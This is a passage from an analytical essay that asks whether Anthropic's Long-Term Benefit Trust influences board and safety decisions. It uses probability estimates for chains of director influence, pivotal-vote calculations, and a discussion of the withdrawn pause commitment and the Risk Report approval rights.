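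The directors chosen by the Trust held a majority for 38 days, until Kreps left on May 22. The Trust had not replaced him by early October. During those months it had chosen only three of the six remaining directors, who could not have outvoted the other three, and loops noted that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Shah's statement is good evidence that the Trust used its power, but the trustees may only have ratified someone else's choices. If Anthropic's executives suggested Hastings and the trustees agreed, the board would look the same as if the executives had chosen him themselves. Anthropic also has some say over who the trustees are. Its board picked the original five, and existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic." KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reported that Daniela Amodei sits on the board's nominating and governance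 committee. Records of who first proposed each director, and of any candidates the trustees turned down, would show how independently the Trust chooses.

### From an appointment to a decision

Suppose the Trust has appointed one member of a five-member board, as in the original design, and management wants to launch a model. The Trust's appointment changes the launch only if all four statements in the table are true. The percentages are invented, and each is the probability that a statement is true if all those above it are true.

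| Link | Hoop test | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust chose someone stockholders would not have chosen | Search records show that stockholders or executives preferred somebody else | 50% |
| That director acted differently from the person stockholders would have chosen | Minutes or messages show the director taking a position the other candidate probably would not have taken | 40% |
| The difference swayed the board | The board's decision differs from what it would have decided with the other candidate | 15% |
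| The board changed what management did | Management's plan just before the board's decision differs from what the company then did | 80% |

The probability that the appointment changed the launch is 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.024, or about 2%. Each of the four links is plausible, but without direct evidence, a claim that depends on all four is unlikely to be true of any particular decision.

There is little public evidence about the first link. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs Novartis and Liddell is a former White House official. Ordinary stockholders often choose people like this, so their résumés are weak evidence that the Trust chose differently than stockholders would have. An appointee known mainly for research on AI risk would have been stronger evidence, because investors seldom look for that in a director. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance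 body, not an AI safety body."

Anthropic's own argument for the Trust partly avoids this problem. The Trust can remove the directors it elects, so it may change how a director behaves even if stockholders would have chosen the same person. But this influence is harder to detect, because the researcher has to compare the director's behavior with how the same person would have acted if someone else could dismiss them, rather than with how another candidate would have acted.

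### When does one vote matter?

The 15% in the table comes from counting votes. On a five-member board that decides by majority, one director's vote is pivotal, meaning that it determines the result, only if the other four split two against two. Suppose each of the four has an 80% chance of supporting management's launch, and each decides independently. There are six ways to choose which two support it, so the probability of an even split is:

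6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.154

The figure would be 37.5% if each of the other directors were as likely to oppose the launch as to support it, but only 1.4% if each had a 95% chance of supporting it. Directors read the same papers and talk to one another, which tends to put them on the same side, so even 15% may be too high for a board that usually agrees with its chief executive. On a board of seven, the other six would have to split three to three, which lowers the 15% to 8%.

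Four of seven directors can decide any ordinary question without persuading the others, so the Trust's majority matters more than any single appointment. But the four must agree, and nothing public suggests that the Trust's directors coordinate their votes.

A defender of the Trust can fairly object that directors do most of their work before a vote. For example, a director might ask about a security test in January, and the board might vote unanimously in March to postpone the launch. No single vote would be pivotal, but without the question the launch might have gone ahead. The Israeli board minutes described earlier support this objection, since directors asked for information far more often than they disagreed with the chief executive.

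Suppose the director also has a 20% chance of persuading enough colleagues when the director's own vote is not pivotal. The probability of swaying the board then rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.32, and the probability for the whole chain rises from about 2% to 5%. Persuasion should also leave evidence. If a director won over three colleagues, those colleagues' emails or the draft resolution may record their earlier view.

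A director's chances of changing different board decisions are not independent, because the Trust appoints the director only once. If the director is no different from the person stockholders would have picked, that is true for every decision. Suppose the appointment settles the first two links, leaving a 20% chance of a director who behaves differently, and the overall chance of changing any one decision is 5%. The chance of changing at least one of ten decisions is then 19%, compared with about 40% if the decisions were independent. It could never exceed 20%, however many decisions the board made.

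### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the dangers of its models, used to include the commitment to pause training that the company withdrew in February 2026. *The Trust*, an anonymous online account, dates the change to February 24, seven weeks before directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust became a majority of Anthropic's board.

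Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so the Trust's appointees were Kreps, Hastings and possibly Liddell, who had been a director for 11 days. They could not have forced the change through without help from other directors. No public minutes or voting records show whether they supported it, opposed it and lost, or obtained something in return.

The withdrawal can reasonably be treated as evidence that the Trust doesn't prevent Anthropic from weakening its safety rules, but it is not conclusive, because trustees might have considered the old commitment a mistake. *The Trust* argues that the old limit gave Anthropic a reason to misreport whether it was approaching that limit. A trustee who agreed could have welcomed the change on safety grounds. Any advice the trustees gave before February 24 would be far more informative than the change itself.

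The current policy gives the Trust a more direct role. Sharma says that the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether risk assessments, and the development or release plans based on them, are adequate. But the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, which sets out the assessment, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose.

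This right is the best place to look for an intervention by the Trust, because it skips most of the chain. The trustees themselves act on a specific document, on a recordable date. If they refused to approve a report and Anthropic then dropped or changed its plan, a researcher would not need to show anything about how directors behaved. If they approved the report as written, they ratified management's plan.

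The rule has a gap, though, because somebody has to decide whether a report relies "heavily" on the comparison with other companies. If the executives who want to proceed make that judgment, they might avoid the trustees by resting their case on a different argument. Sharma asked who makes sure that Anthropic obtains the required approvals, and how the company would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust. It would be worth investigating if a draft report relied on the comparison and the final version did not.

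### Decisions to release or restrict models

Before each release, a group of Anthropic employees called the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. According to Sharma's summary of the securities filing, the company then decides case by case, and may delay a release, limit who can use the model or keep it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this work.

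Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on such questions. So when Anthropic restricts a model, the obvious explanation is that its staff found a danger and its executives acted on it. The government could also be the cause, since it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. A restriction would be about as likely with or without the Trust's influence, so it is hardly evidence either way.

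The safety and risk committee could connect the Trust to these decisions. KSL reported that the committee's members were Narasimhan and Liddell when Anthropic filed for its listing. The Trust had chosen one and perhaps both of them. If the committee's papers showed that management had planned a general release, that Narasimhan asked for a smaller group of first users, and that the company then limited access, that would be strong evidence of influence by a director the Trust had chosen. Crediting the Trust itself would still require arguing that a director elected by stockholders would not have made the same request.

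Anthropic describes the Trust's role in broad terms. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the Trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI." In October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that trustees advise the company's leadership on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. These descriptions make it more plausible that trustees hear about important decisions in time to influence them, but they do not identify a decision that the trustees' advice changed. No published statement by Anthropic or the Trust, or published commentary on the filing, appears to identify one either.

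### Why is there so little evidence?

The Trust may have had no reason to intervene. The founders designed it to restrain their own company, and they may have run Anthropic in a way the trustees approve of. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the Trust to concern itself mainly with extreme events and long-range issues, so a few years without visible intervention would be expected. Executives may also have dropped plans they expected the trustees or their directors to oppose.

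The other explanation is that the Trust doesn't constrain management. The trustees may know that the founders and employees could overrule them, and so limit which decisions they contest, or they may not know enough to disagree. Paul Christiano, now a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, was one of the original trustees. By late October 2026 the trustees were Shah, who runs a global health organization; Bernanke; the physicist Christopher Stubbs; and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the Trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but was weaker on the danger of losing control of AI.

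The trustees' independence is also open to question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the Trust in January and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But if trustees regularly moved into management, the other trustees would have a reason to stay on good terms with executives.

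The long vacancy on the board fits the skeptical explanation slightly better, since trustees who wanted to restrain management would have hurried to restore their majority. If the chance of a vacancy this long were 60% with trustees determined to act as a check and 80% otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 0.75, which would lower a reader's confidence that the trustees were determined to act as a check from 50% to 43%. It should not fall much further, because finding a good director takes time, and Anthropic spent a year choosing the first trustees.

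Evidence from a disagreement would separate the two explanations much better than further years of silence. For example, the trustees might have appointed a director the founders opposed, sent back a Risk Report, or objected after receiving notice of a major transaction. If management gave way, the Trust had real power, even if it used it only once. If management went ahead, or the founders began gathering employees' votes to change the trust agreement, the skeptics would have a strong case.

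Without an open conflict to study, the withdrawal of the pause commitment is a good place to start, because it was important and Anthropic has already announced the outcome. If the trustees wrote beforehand that they favored the change, they had no reason to resist it. If they wrote that they opposed it, and Anthropic published management's first draft unchanged, the Trust did not constrain the company on that occasion.
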